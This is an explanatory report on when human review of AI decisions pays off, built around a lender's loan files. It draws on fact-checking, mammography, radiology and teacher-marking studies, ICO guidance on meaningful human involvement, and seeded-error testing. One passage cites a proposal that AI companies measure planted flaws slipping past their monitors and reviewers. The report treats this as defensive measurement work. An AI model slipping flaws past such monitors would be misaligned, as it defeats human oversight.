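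The table applies the lender's prices to four points on the curve from the first stage.

| Model's probability (x) | Model alone | Person, V(x) | Change | An £8 review pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 76% | 73% | −3 points | Never pays |
| 0.50 | 50% | 62% | +12 points | £67 |
| 0.57 | 57% | 64% | +7 points | £114 |
| 0.81 | 81% | 79% | −2 points | Never pays |

Participants lost accuracy on the confident cases mainly because they trusted their own research too much. When they said a statement was definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. The researchers estimate that removing this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while getting people to weigh the model's probability properly would have added only 0.1. They contrast this with earlier work on professional radiologists, who judged their own evidence well but gave the AI too little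 credit. Participants also put in less effort when the model was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the model gave a probability of 1 than when it gave 0.5.

The researchers then used the first-stage curve to design five policies and predict how accurate each would be. In September 2024 they tested all five on 2,000 new participants, who judged eight statements under each.

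| Who decides | What the person sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model if confident (below 0.33 or above 0.69), otherwise a person | The model's probability | 74.9% |
| Model if confident (below 0.40 or above 0.67), otherwise a person | Only the average for all statements sent to people | 74.7% |
| A person, always | One of three probabilities: 0.24, 0.57 or 0.81 | 72.5% |
| A person, always | The model's probability | 72.3% |
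| A person, always | Only the overall share of true statements | 68.9% |

The model alone would have scored 73.3%, so having a person decide every case with the model's help was slightly worse than using no people. Dividing the cases between people and the model was 1.6 points better than the model alone.

For the statements that people judged, seeing the model's probability raised overall accuracy by only 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance. A lender with similar results could hide the model's probability from reviewers of doubtful files with almost no loss of accuracy, which would be useful if seeing it makes reviewers defer to the model.

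All five predictions came within 1.6 points of the measured results. The largest error was for people who saw no probabilities for individual statements. They did better than predicted, probably because statements that were easy for the model were also easier for people.

### What a better model changes

The same curve can be used to estimate how much work a stronger model would leave for people. Agarwal and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web search on 5,000 of the statements, and it judged 86.4% of them correctly. Under the best policy, the share of statements worth sending to people fell from 45.5% with GPT-4o to 13.9% with Sol, and the estimated gain in accuracy over full automation fell from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. Having people decide everything with Sol's help would have lowered accuracy to 83.0%.

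The value of each review fell too. Dividing the gain by the share of statements that people judged gives about five fewer errors per 100 reviews with GPT-4o and about three with Sol. At £8 a review, reviewing the whole group would break even if an error cost roughly £160 with GPT-4o or £280 with Sol. Review would therefore still be worthwhile for the lender, whose errors cost £500 each. Most of the statements left for people were near the edge of the range where they beat the model, so an organisation whose errors cost less should review only those nearest the middle of that range.

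These estimates assume, perhaps wrongly, that people would be as accurate on statements that Sol rates at 0.5 as on those that GPT-4o rated at 0.5. GPT-4o may have rated a statement at 0.5 because it couldn't look it up, which a person with a search link can easily do. If Sol still rates a statement at 0.5 after searching the web, a person who runs the same search may not do much better. However, the researchers examined 20 of Sol's apparent errors and judged that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

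The participants were also lay people doing one task. An experienced loan officer might beat the model over a much wider range of x, or a narrower one, so the lender should use this experiment's method to measure its own curve.

The experiment counted every error equally, but a lender's errors differ in cost. Suppose a bad loan costs the lender £800 and a wrongful refusal costs £200, which averages £500 if the two are equally common. At x = 0.8, granting the loan carries a 20% chance of losing £800, and refusing it carries an 80% chance of losing £200, so both have an expected cost of £160. The choice is therefore hardest for applications near 0.8, and a rule that picked files near 0.5 would send reviewers to the wrong ones. The lender should review a file if the expected cost of a person's decision is more than £8 below that of the model's best choice.

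### AI-supported breast screening in Sweden

A Swedish trial with about 106,000 women tested a less drastic way to use a model's score. The score determined how many radiologists looked at each scan, but at least one always did. European screening programmes normally use two.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of AI in breast cancer screening. In one half of the trial, the AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scans scored 8 or above they could also turn on marks highlighting suspicious areas. In the other half, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

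| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The last two rows come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The trial's main measure was the rate of cancers that appear between screenings, or within two years of the last one, because these include cancers that the readers missed. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial did show that the rate was no more than 20% higher, the limit set in advance. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI.

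Like the fact-checking experiment, the trial sent extra people to the cases where the answer was least certain, which were the scans with the highest scores. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an interim report by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues on the first 80,000 women, found cancer in only 208 of the 2,875 women with a score of 10, or about 7%, and in six of the 30,464 with scores of 1 to 7. A careless reading was therefore most likely to miss a cancer among the high-scoring scans.

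Radiologists also often overruled the AI. They had instructions to call back women whose scans were in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but in the full trial they called back only 39% of these women. If the clinic had automatically called back all of them, false alarms would have risen sharply.

The trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from the allocation of readers, because the radiologists also saw the AI's scores and marks. The setting was favourable, with mostly experienced radiologists at a single centre using one AI system and one make of scanner.

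The trial also did not test what would happen if nobody read the low-risk scans. One radiologist read each of the 30,464 low-risk scans, and this found six cancers, or about one per 5,000 scans. Lång and colleagues assume a speed of 50 scans an hour, so each cancer found took about 100 hours of reading. A screening programme may well decide that this review is worthwhile because of the consequences of missing a cancer, even though uncertainty alone would not justify it.

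### When referrals exceed reviewers' hours

Any rule for choosing cases also determines how much work reviewers have, which can differ from what was planned. The Swedish AI's supplier had set the scores so that about a tenth of scans would score 10, but only 7.2% did. Reviewers had less work as a result, but they would have had more if the share had been higher than planned.

Suppose an ordinary review takes the lender's staff 15 minutes. Five reviewers who each have 110 hours a month can review 2,200 applications in that time. Each month the lender sends them 2,000 uncertain applications and 160 chosen at random from the rest, which fills 98% of their time and leaves almost no room for a busy week.

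Files wait much longer as reviewers get busier. In queueing theory, if files arrive at random and vary widely in length, the average wait for a single reviewer is the review time multiplied by u/(1 − u), where u is the share of time the reviewer is busy. With 15-minute reviews, the average wait is one hour when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, just over two hours at 90% and about 12 working hours at 98%. Waits are shorter when five reviewers share a queue, but they also rise steeply as the reviewers approach full use.

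When the workload exceeds 100% of reviewers' capacity, the queue grows for as long as the overload lasts. Suppose the lender sends reviewers every application whose probability falls between two fixed cutoffs, and a new kind of applicant raises the number of uncertain files from 2,000 to 2,600. Reviewers now receive 2,760 files a month, 560 more than they can handle. After three months, 1,680 files are waiting, and a new one waits more than three weeks for review. Someone trying to buy a home may lose it in that time, just as they could if the lender had refused the loan.

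Reviewers can prevent the queue by working faster. To clear 2,760 files in the same hours, they would have to spend 12 minutes on each instead of 15. Waiting times would then look normal, and the damage would appear only in V(x), which the lender may not be measuring. The lender should therefore track minutes per file as well as queue length.

A fixed share avoids both problems but can hide a rise in uncertain applications. If the lender always reviews the 20% of applications the model is least certain about, the workload stays steady as long as the number of applications does. But if the model becomes unsure about 40% of applications, half of the doubtful ones get no review, and the review queue is no longer than before. A lender that uses a fixed share should therefore also count how many applications fall between the old cutoffs.

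When reviewers' time is limited, the lender should rank files by the expected saving per minute of review. For a typical file at x = 0.5, review might cut the chance of a £500 error by 12 percentage points, an expected saving of £60 for 15 minutes' work, or £4 a minute. For a complex business loan, it might cut the chance of a £5,000 error by four points, saving £200 but taking an hour, or £3.33 a minute. The typical file should go first, even though an error on it would be less costly. The lender should first set aside time for appeals and the random sample, because the sample would always rank last, and then work down the list until the remaining hours run out.

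The lender also has to decide what happens to files that staff don't review in time. If a refusal letter goes out automatically after two days, staff who were supposed to approve every refusal can now only veto it. In Baum and Laux's terms, the review has changed from a gate to a switch. The alternative is to hold the letter until someone is free, which keeps the control intact but makes the applicant wait. Whichever it chooses, the lender should log every file that passes its deadline without a review, so that nobody later counts it as approved by a person.

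## Getting reviewers to notice errors

Sending a model's error to a reviewer helps only if the reviewer notices it. The lender's calculation was based on the assumption that reviewers catch half the errors they see and wrongly reverse 1% of correct decisions. Both numbers depend on how much weight reviewers give the model's answer. Reviewers who give it too much weight approve its errors, which is called automation bias, while those who give it too little overturn correct decisions.

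### Teachers and a wrong mark

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. The teachers also saw a list of which of the five answers were correct, so they could work out the fair mark by counting. Four answers were correct in one version and only one in the other, which made the fair marks 8 and 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5, and others that an AI had. Each teacher then gave a mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair mark.

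| | Average gap, "colleague" label | Average gap, "AI" label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Mark too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

The AI label made the gap about 22% larger when the mark was too harsh. It made no significant difference when the mark was too lenient, though the interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. In a combined analysis, the label's effect did differ between harsh and lenient marks.

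The gaps are large under either label. A teacher who kept the 5 would have been 3 points out, and the average teacher was between 1.4 and 1.9 points out even with the answers already checked. The 5 probably pulled teachers' marks towards it, whoever had supposedly given it. But no group marked the exercise without seeing a 5 first, so some of the gap may come from teachers' own habits, such as giving credit for effort.

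The label clearly affected teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, but had little or no effect on the others. Some of these comparisons are too imprecise to rely on, but the results give organisations no reason to expect their most technically confident staff to be their most sceptical reviewers.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let harsh AI marks stand because harshness made the AI look competent. The evidence for this is weaker, because the researchers asked about competence only after teachers had given their marks, and teachers rated the human marker as more competent in both versions.

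### Radiologists and a good AI

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), which shares two authors with the fact-checking experiment, had earlier found the opposite problem among specialists. In the study, 227 professional radiologists judged chest X-rays drawn from 324 patients. They saw the X-ray alone, or with the AI's probability for each condition, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers compared their answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

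The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities brought their judgements about 18% closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. Their accuracy rose when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, and fell when it gave an intermediate one. Seeing the probabilities also made radiologists who had been unsure more accurate, and those who had been confident that nothing was wrong less accurate.

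To explain this, the researchers estimated how radiologists combined the two opinions. The model uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

log-odds after seeing the AI = b · (AI's evidence) + d · (own log-odds)

For someone who combined the evidence correctly, b and d would both equal 1, as long as "AI's evidence" included only what they didn't already know. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.87 for d, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight they should have. They also treated its opinion as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

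### How reviewers can defer too much and too little

Suppose a radiologist thinks a condition is 50% likely, and the AI's evidence favours it by 9 to 1. If the AI has picked up something the radiologist missed, the radiologist's estimate should rise to 90%, but a weight of 0.26 on the AI's evidence raises it only to about 64%. If the AI is reacting to a shadow that the radiologist has already considered, its evidence adds nothing and the estimate should stay at 50%, so a rise to 64% is too large.

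The choice of test cases also affects the results. Every teacher saw a wrong mark, so giving it any weight counted against them. The radiologists saw the real output of a fairly accurate AI, so ignoring it usually made them less accurate. Someone who behaved the same way in both experiments could therefore look gullible in the teachers' and stubborn in the radiologists'.

Earlier studies support the same conclusion. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. Those experiments predate today's models, which are better than people at many more tasks.

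For the lender, this means that a remedy has to help reviewers tell wrong decisions from right ones. Making them more suspicious of everything is a poor goal, because the lender's 2,000 least certain applications contain 240 wrong decisions and 1,760 right ones. Catching one more percentage point of the errors removes 2.4 wrong decisions, while reversing one more percentage point of the correct decisions adds 17.6. A campaign against automation bias that raised the catch rate from 50% to 57% would therefore do slightly more harm than good if it also raised wrongful reversals from 1% to 2%.

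The lender should also measure wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals separately. The teachers' results suggest that a harsh machine decision may be harder to correct than a lenient one, which would leave wrongly refused applicants with less protection. But experiments on mock medical diagnosis found no significant difference between false alarms and missed cases, so the pattern may not carry over to loans.

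### Warnings

Those diagnosis experiments mainly tested warnings. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked students and online volunteers to classify pictures of tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI advised them on 60 pictures and was wrong on ten, all with the same mix of colours. The table shows how often people misclassified those ten while the AI was advising them.

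| Experiment | People | No warning | Warning | No AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Told the AI's accuracy | 175 | 29% | 13% if told "20% wrong"; 20% if told "80% correct" | – |
| 2. Told that AI can be biased and make errors | 198 | About 30% | 17% | – |
| 3. Same warning as in experiment 2 | 243 | 35% | 32% | 4% |

Warnings helped in the first two experiments, but in the third the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Vicente and Matute recommend stating an AI's error rate rather than its accuracy, but their data support this only weakly, because the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups was not significant either.

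The final column of the table matters more than the warning. It shows that people without the AI almost never misclassified these pictures, so the bad advice caused most of the errors. People made these errors even though they knew the AI was fallible, because knowing how often a system is wrong does not tell a reviewer which case is wrong. In the third experiment, 81% of those who received no warning said they had noticed the AI making errors, and on average they put its error rate at 19%, close to the true 17%.

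A warning is still worth giving, because it costs almost nothing and each extra percentage point of errors caught among the lender's 2,000 files saves £1,200 a month. In the first experiment, warned participants also did no worse on the pictures where the AI was right. But the task was easy, and nobody measured whether the effect lasts after people have seen the same message for months, so the lender should not assume that adding a warning has raised its catch rate.

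A more specific warning, such as "This model often misreads income from self-employment", may work better than "AI can make mistakes" because it gives reviewers something to check. None of the three experiments tested a warning of this kind.

### Deciding before seeing the model's answer

A reviewer who doesn't know the model's answer can't defer to it. Hiding the answer should work best where people are good at the task unaided, as they were with the tissue pictures. It may also do little harm on doubtful cases, since the fact-checkers judged those almost as accurately without the model's probability.

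It is harder to decide what to do when the reviewer and the model disagree. Suppose the lender's reviewers decide the 2,000 uncertain files without seeing the model's answers and are right on 85% of them, while the model is right on 88%. If their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on 468 files, with the model right on 264 and the reviewer right on 204. Always using the reviewer's decision would raise the number of wrong decisions from the model's 240 to 300.

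A second reviewer, who also doesn't see the earlier answers, could settle the disagreements. If that person is also right 85% of the time, the total falls to about 106:

| Source of remaining errors | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Model and first reviewer agreed, and both were wrong | 36 |
| First reviewer was right, but the second sided with the model | 31 |
| Model was right, but both reviewers were wrong | 40 |
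| **Total** | **About 106** |

The extra 468 reviews cost about £3,700 and leave the lender with 134 fewer wrong decisions than the model would make alone, compared with about 102 fewer under ordinary review. The true gain would be smaller, because both reviewers will often misjudge the files the model gets wrong. The lender could find out how much smaller by running the procedure on a few hundred files and fully rechecking them.

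Asking the same reviewer to reconsider after seeing the model's answer is cheaper, but it may not work. In one part of the radiology experiment, 35 radiologists read 50 patients' X-rays without the AI and then again with it. The estimates of how radiologists misused the AI come partly from this group, so recording a first opinion did not clearly prevent the misuse. This part of the experiment can't separate the effect of the AI from that of a second look, and it had no comparison group that skipped the first reading.

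Even so, recording reviewers' first opinions lets the lender see when the model's answer changed their decision, for example from "grant" to "refuse". Ordinary review records only the final decision, so the lender cannot tell whether a reviewer agreed with the model or deferred to it.

### Explanations and extra facts

Explanations may not reduce automation bias, although developers often offer them so that reviewers can spot bad reasoning by the model. Vicente and Matute report that Vaccaro and colleagues found explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Explanations can also make decisions worse. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data, describes a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants. They chose less accurately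 when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, easily understood explanation.

An explanation normally describes the information the model used. If the model refused an applicant because of low income, the screen will show "low income" whether the income figure is correct or comes from a broken data feed. To find the fault, the reviewer needs to see the applicant's payslip.

There is better evidence for giving reviewers new facts. In the radiology experiment, giving radiologists the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%, while showing them the AI's probabilities produced no significant improvement. This gain is modest, but it suggests the lender should pay for evidence the model lacks before it pays for explanations. For example, a reviewer could phone the applicant about a gap in employment or look at the original bank statement.

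### Time, training and pay

The EDPS recommends giving reviewers enough time for each file, but the experiments on teachers, radiologists and tissue pictures did not vary the time allowed, so they don't show how many more errors a longer review would catch. Doubling a review from 15 minutes to 30 would cost the lender another £8 a file, or £16,000 a month for 2,000 files. Each percentage point added to the catch rate is worth £1,200 a month, so the rate would have to rise by just over 13 points, from 50% to about 63%, to cover that cost. A trial on a few hundred files would show whether such a rise is realistic. The lender would also need twice as many reviewers, since the present five are already busy 98% of the time.

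Evidence on training is mostly indirect. Before they began, all the radiologists received written instructions, a video, figures on the AI's accuracy and 50 example cases with its output. They also had to pass a comprehension test. They still misused the AI's probabilities, so the training was not enough. Because they all received it, the experiment doesn't show how they would have done without it.

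The radiologists' examples showed the AI's output on each X-ray. Training could instead have reviewers decide real past cases, including ones the model got wrong, and tell them the right answer after each one. This is reasonable to try because it practises the skill that review requires, but the lender would not know its effect on reviewers until it measured it. One way to measure it is to place seeded errors, which are cases with known wrong answers, among the real cases.

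Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists a chance at a $120 bonus that depended on their accuracy, but it had no significant effect. These radiologists already performed about as well as those who had first read the same X-rays in hospital. A bonus may do more for reviewers who aren't trying, but it cannot help someone who doesn't know how to combine two opinions.

### Loss of skill

Reviewers who always work with a model may slowly lose the ability to work without it, and they may also pick up its mistakes. After the 60 pictures with advice, Vicente and Matute gave people 25 more without the AI. In the third experiment, people who had received advice and no warning misclassified 24% of the pictures on which the AI used to be wrong, while people who had never had advice misclassified 6%. People who had received advice and a warning misclassified 15%, which was not significantly different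 from either group. People who had used the AI also leaned towards its past mistakes on new pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells.

This happened within about a quarter of an hour, on a task that people could do almost perfectly alone, so reviewers can learn a model's bias quickly. The result does not show how fast a loan officer's broader judgement fades over months or years, or whether the effect of a short session wears off.

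The usual proposal is rotation, in which reviewers spend some of their time deciding cases without the model to stay in practice. The tissue experiment offers limited support for this. Errors fell from 35% to 24% once the AI was off, but the remaining gap suggests that time away from the model does not immediately undo its influence. The experiment also does not show how often reviewers should rotate.

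The lender can get some of this practice without a separate programme. Each reviewer could decide 20 files a month without seeing the model's answer. If an expert then fully rechecks those files, the lender can also see whether unaided accuracy is falling. Twenty files are too few to judge one reviewer in one month, but five reviewers would decide 1,200 in a year, enough to detect a drop in the group's accuracy from 85% to 80%. Some of the reviewers should have used the model for only a short time. If accuracy falls only among long-term users, loss of skill is a more likely cause than harder files.

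### The UK test of meaningful involvement

The law can also depend on whether reviewers really review. UK data protection law requires extra safeguards when an organisation makes a significant decision about someone without "meaningful human involvement". The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) explains how the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, interprets the phrase. The reviewer should:

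- assess the decision at a point when doing so can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
- take into account the relevant information behind the decision.

The person must meet these criteria for each decision, before the organisation applies it. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions still have no human involvement. Having people design the system doesn't count either. The ICO also tells organisations to record how the person took part.

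The ICO published this text as a draft on 31 March 2026. The law firm Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* expected the final version later that year, followed by a statutory code of practice. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming on 13 November, which suggests that the draft had not yet been finalised. The requirement for meaningful involvement is already law, so an organisation shouldn't wait for the final wording.

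The ICO gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant decision. If the lender's staff properly consider the 2,000 uncertain applications before any letter goes out, those decisions can fall outside the rules for solely automated decisions. Checking 160 of the other 8,000 at random helps estimate errors, but it does not exempt the whole group. The lender must treat the unreviewed decisions as solely automated and give those applicants the required safeguards, including a way to contest the result. Stricter conditions apply if the lender relies on sensitive information such as health data.

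### What employers called decision support

Organisations can easily misjudge whether a person is really making their decisions. For *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 about tools that score job applicants. Most said the tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager saw the scores and chose who went forward. But according to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the evidence indicated that in practice employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

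An ICO case study describes a tool that rates job candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but reads the green candidates' answers, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers these rejections solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button. Candidates for the same job can therefore receive different kinds of decision, depending on their score.

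A manager with 100 jobs and 10,000 applicants has an obvious reason to work this way. Reading the green files helps to fill the jobs, and the employer is unlikely to learn that a red candidate would have been excellent. Similarly, the lender's repayment records cover only the loans it granted, so they can't show which rejected applicants would have repaid. In both cases, the organisation has least reason to notice the people it wrongly rejected.

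These findings come from employers who volunteered to talk, and the ICO did not audit them. The ICO's *Key findings* notes that the ICO studied processes, not outcomes, so the findings don't show how many candidates were wrongly rejected. They do give a reason to distrust what organisations report about their own checking. In government research cited in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. Many of the employers who spoke to the ICO might have said the same in good faith.

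The lender can look for the same pattern in its own logs. If reviewers spend eleven minutes on files that the model would grant and two minutes on files it would refuse, they are probably accepting the refusals without properly checking them. Such a gap would be hard to explain otherwise, though equal times would not prove that reviewers were paying attention.

### When the organisation prevents review

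Reviewers can notice an error and still let it through. The EDPS lists common mistaken assumptions about oversight, and several concern the organisation more than the reviewer's attention. One is that people with formal authority to override a system will feel able to use that authority. Another is that they will want to use it to benefit the person affected.

Poland's employment services used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. Better screens or warnings would not have solved these problems.

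In Australia's Robodebt scheme, a system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and produced debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but internal targets rewarded the number issued, and many employees processed them without proper review. Such a target can defeat almost any measure meant to help reviewers notice errors, because a reviewer who stops to investigate falls behind colleagues who don't.

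The EDPS also describes an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. They were no more likely to follow recommendations from an AI designed to be fair than from one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. This matters to the lender because its reviewers know that bad loans cost their employer money and may feel that refusing is the safe choice. If the lender wants them to correct wrongful refusals, it has to say so in their instructions and count those corrections as good work.

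Before blaming automation bias for a low catch rate, the lender can ask each reviewer which decision they last wanted to change but didn't, and why. A reviewer might answer "I didn't have the bank statement" or "my manager sends those back." These problems need different fixes, and neither is caused by inattention.

### Does review mainly shift blame?

Critics of human review complain that reviewers miss errors and, more seriously, that a reviewer's signature makes an automated decision look like a person's and leaves the reviewer to take the blame when it goes wrong. The lender could tell a refused applicant that an experienced member of staff had considered the case. If the refusal was wrong, the lender could discipline that employee, who had only a few minutes and a misleading score to work with. It would also have less reason to fix the model, since someone was supposedly catching its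 mistakes.

The EDPS accepts much of this. It warns against using a human reviewer to deflect accountability or to justify deploying a system that doesn't work well enough. One of its examples is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver was watching a television programme. US investigators also found that Uber's design hadn't done enough to make sure the driver was paying attention, and blaming the driver alone would have left that problem unfixed.

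People do sometimes add something the system lacks. Radiologists judged X-rays better when they had the patient's history, and the fact-checkers were more accurate than GPT-4o on statements where its confidence was low. Removing people from those cases would have produced more errors. The EDPS therefore treats review as one safeguard among several and holds the organisation, as well as the reviewer, responsible for making it work. It also suggests that organisations should presume decisions are automated where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations.

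That reply works only for organisations that know what their reviewers catch. An organisation that has never measured this can't tell whether its reviewers catch errors or just sign off decisions, and the critics may well be right about it. The lender could adopt the EDPS's presumption as a working rule. It would tell applicants that a person decided their case only if rechecks show that reviewers reduce errors in that type of file. Otherwise, it would tell them that the decision was automated and offer an appeal. When an error gets past a reviewer who followed the procedure, the lender should log it against the procedure and its named owner, who can change the time allowed, the evidence on the screen or the model.

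## Measuring how well reviewers perform

The lender has so far only assumed its reviewers' catch rate and rate of wrongful reversals. It can measure both, but not from how often reviewers change the model's decision, a figure it probably already has.

### Why the override rate misleads

If e is the model's error rate, and c and w are again the shares of errors caught and of correct decisions wrongly reversed, then

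override rate = e · c + (1 − e) · w

The first term counts overrides that fix an error, and the second counts overrides that create one. Very different reviewers can therefore have the same total. Suppose two reviewers each check 10,000 decisions, of which 400 are wrong.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors caught | 50% | 10% |
| Share of correct decisions wrongly reversed | 1% | 2.7% |
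| Errors corrected | 200 | 40 |
| New errors | 96 | 259 |
| **Override rate** | **3.0%** | **3.0%** |
| **Wrong decisions after review** | **296** | **619** |

Reviewer B does more harm than having no review at all, and the override rate gives no hint of it.

Changes in the override rate are just as hard to interpret. If the model's error rate rises from 4% to 6%, Reviewer A's override rate rises to 3.9% even though A works as before. Police in Spain use a system called VioGén to estimate how much danger a victim of domestic violence faces. According to the EDPS, outside auditors found that officers went along with what it recommended 95% of the time. That result would fit a system that is wrong 5% of the time and officers who catch every error, or a system that is wrong 25% of the time and officers who catch a fifth of the errors.

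The override rate sets an upper limit on the catch rate. If full rechecks show that the model is wrong in 4% of cases and reviewers change only 0.5% of decisions, they catch at most an eighth of the errors. An organisation therefore needs to know its model's error rate before it can treat a very low override rate as a warning.

An expert could fully recheck only the overridden files. About 68% of A's overrides would turn out to be right, compared with 13% of B's. This would distinguish the two reviewers, but it wouldn't measure errors in the files they left alone. Fully rechecking a random sample of everything they reviewed would measure both c and w, but precise estimates would take many rechecks. Rechecking 200 of the lender's 2,000 least certain applications would find about 24 model errors. If reviewers had caught 12 of them, the 95% interval for the catch rate would run from 31% to 69%.

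### Seeded errors

Seeded errors measure the catch rate sooner, because each one tests whether a reviewer catches it. Airports have used them for years in a technique called threat image projection. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the images of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was inserted. If it was, the screener looks at the bag's image again without it.

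In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They also had results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. The odds that a screener passed a covert test rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in their score on the planted images. However, screeners found 79% of the real items on average, a smaller share than of the planted ones. Scores on planted cases are therefore good for comparing reviewers or tracking a trend, but they probably overstate how many real errors reviewers catch.

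The lender could take old applications that the model decided wrongly, change the identifying details and put them in the review queue. Its software must stop any letter from going out, and leave these files out of the override rate and the drift figures.

The lender should also plant files that the model decided correctly, because seeded errors measure only c. A reviewer who reversed every decision would catch all of them. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. If the lender's reviewers reversed decisions at those rates, they would correct about 106 errors in the 2,000 uncertain files and introduce about 176.

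Placing the errors directly in the review queue also leaves untested the rule that decides which files reach it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies measure the share of planted flaws that get past both their automated monitors and their human reviewers. For the lender, the least certain fifth of applications contains 60% of the model's errors, and reviewers catch half of those. An error planted at the start of the process would have only about a 30% chance of being caught, so reporting only the reviewers' 50% catch rate would overstate how well the control works.

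### Making them realistic

A planted case is a poor test if reviewers can recognise it as planted. When airports test screeners by inserting stored images of threats into X-ray images, a threat can end up at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners search images that other screeners had rated for such flaws. About one image in six had a badly aligned threat, and screeners found those threats more easily. The researchers estimate that without these flaws the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. The problem was much rarer in packed bags than among loose items in a tray, so they recommend inserting threats into images of moderately complex bags.

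A test loan file has the equivalent flaw if it contains a contradiction that no real file would. For example, if someone creates an error by changing the income on the form but not on the payslip, reviewers may learn to look for mismatched figures. Using complete old files avoids this, as long as the dates and other details still make sense.

If the lender planted only old errors that reviewers had once caught, the test would tend to overstate how well they perform. Errors found through full rechecks of random files are better, because they include ones that nobody noticed at the time. The planted errors should also be about as large as real ones. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 29% of the planted errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off, so a tester could nearly double the score by choosing larger errors.

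### How many are enough

Suppose the lender plants 50 errors in a month and its reviewers catch 35. Their measured catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 81%. This is precise enough to support reviewing the least certain fifth of applications, which breaks even at a catch rate of about 21%, well below the interval. Reviewing every application breaks even at 64%, which is inside the interval, so the lender would need more tests to decide whether to do that. If reviewers caught 140 out of 200, the interval would narrow to about 63% to 76%, which still just includes 64%.

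The 50 files would cost £400 in review time. They would also push the workload slightly over capacity, because the five reviewers have room for only 40 more files a month. The lender would have to spread the tests over a longer period or free up some of the reviewers' time.

Judging individuals takes far more tests. Each of the five reviewers would see ten seeded errors a month, and someone who caught seven could have a true catch rate between 40% and 89%. Buser and colleagues measured the reliability of the airport's screener scores, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than luck. A reliability of 0.7, which they consider enough for a first indication or for comparing groups, took about 100 tests per screener while the average score was below 90%. If a score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining, they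 recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 tests on average over the whole period. At ten tests a month, the lender would need almost two years. These figures depend on how much reviewers differ, so they are only a rough guide outside airports.

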